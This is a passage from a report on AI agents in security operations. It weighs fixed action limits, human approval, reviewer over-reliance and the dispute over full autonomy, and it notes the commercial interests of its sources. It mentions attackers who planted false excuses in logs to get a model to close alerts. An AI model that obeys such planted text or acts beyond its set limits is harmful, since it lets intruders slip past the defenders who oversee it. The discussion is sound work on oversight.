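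The evidence for fixed limits is indirect. In Canale's tests, a rule about which alerts a model could close roughly halved the success rate of attackers who planted false excuses in the logs. Any limit can be wrong for a particular attack. If ransomware reaches 200 laptops in ten minutes, an agent that can isolate only ten an hour is nearly useless, so someone on call must be able to raise the limit quickly.

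These arrangements work better together. Limits set in advance can cover the common cases, and anything outside those limits can require approval. The team then has fewer reviews to do and enough time to do them properly.

For important decisions, reviewers could record their own verdict before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Recording a verdict first takes longer, though, and Singh and colleagues warn that such methods can also make people reject good advice. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided, so a link to the relevant log entry is probably more useful than another paragraph of reasoning. A team can test its reviews by planting a few wrong recommendations during an exercise and counting how many of them reviewers approve.

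### The dispute over full autonomy

Supporters of autonomy mainly cite speed. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and fix threats at machine speed. The fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's data broke out in 27 seconds, which is too short for anyone to review an alert properly. Even the average breakout time is only about as long as the median containment time with human review in Canale's simulation.

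The British government is also planning for more autonomy. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants to build a national "Cyber Shield" of agents that find weaknesses and defend against attacks, and Computer Weekly reports that they wouldn't necessarily need human intervention. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists reliable, explainable AI among the plan's requirements, with agents under the control of individual organisations.

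Hammar told Help Net Security that full autonomy is unrealistic in the next few years because networks, attacks, security environments and regulations all differ. He expects people to spend more of their time guiding and validating the system.

The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. One difference is that an attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another target, while the defender has to keep that server running. According to CyberMaterial, the NCSC and its partner agencies in four other countries have also warned that problems are harder to detect when agents act faster than people can review their actions.

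Several of these sources have a commercial interest in their conclusions. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Prophet Security sell AI for security operations, and Anthropic sells the coding agent whose automatic review it recommends, so all four benefit from evidence that attackers are fast or human reviewers are careless. Rapid7 also sells security automation but writes that high-impact actions such as containment still need oversight. That position benefits Rapid7 too, because it sells monitoring by human analysts. The NCSC is a public agency. Hammar and his colleagues are academics who released their model and code for free, though they too are promoting a tool that advises people.

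The two sides are often talking about different actions. Hammar's objection is strong when applied to a complete response, which includes removing the attacker and restoring services on a network the agent may not understand. It is much weaker when applied to isolating an ordinary laptop, where a mistake means a few hours of lost work. The argument from speed is strongest in the first few minutes of an attack, and it does not justify letting an agent wipe a disk without asking.

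People would disagree about what an agent should do when a payment server looks compromised at 2 a.m. and the person who could approve its isolation is asleep. Waiting could let the intruder spread, but isolating the server could stop the company's sales over a false alarm. The company has to decide in advance whether the agent may disconnect the server, how strong the evidence must be, and whom it should wake.
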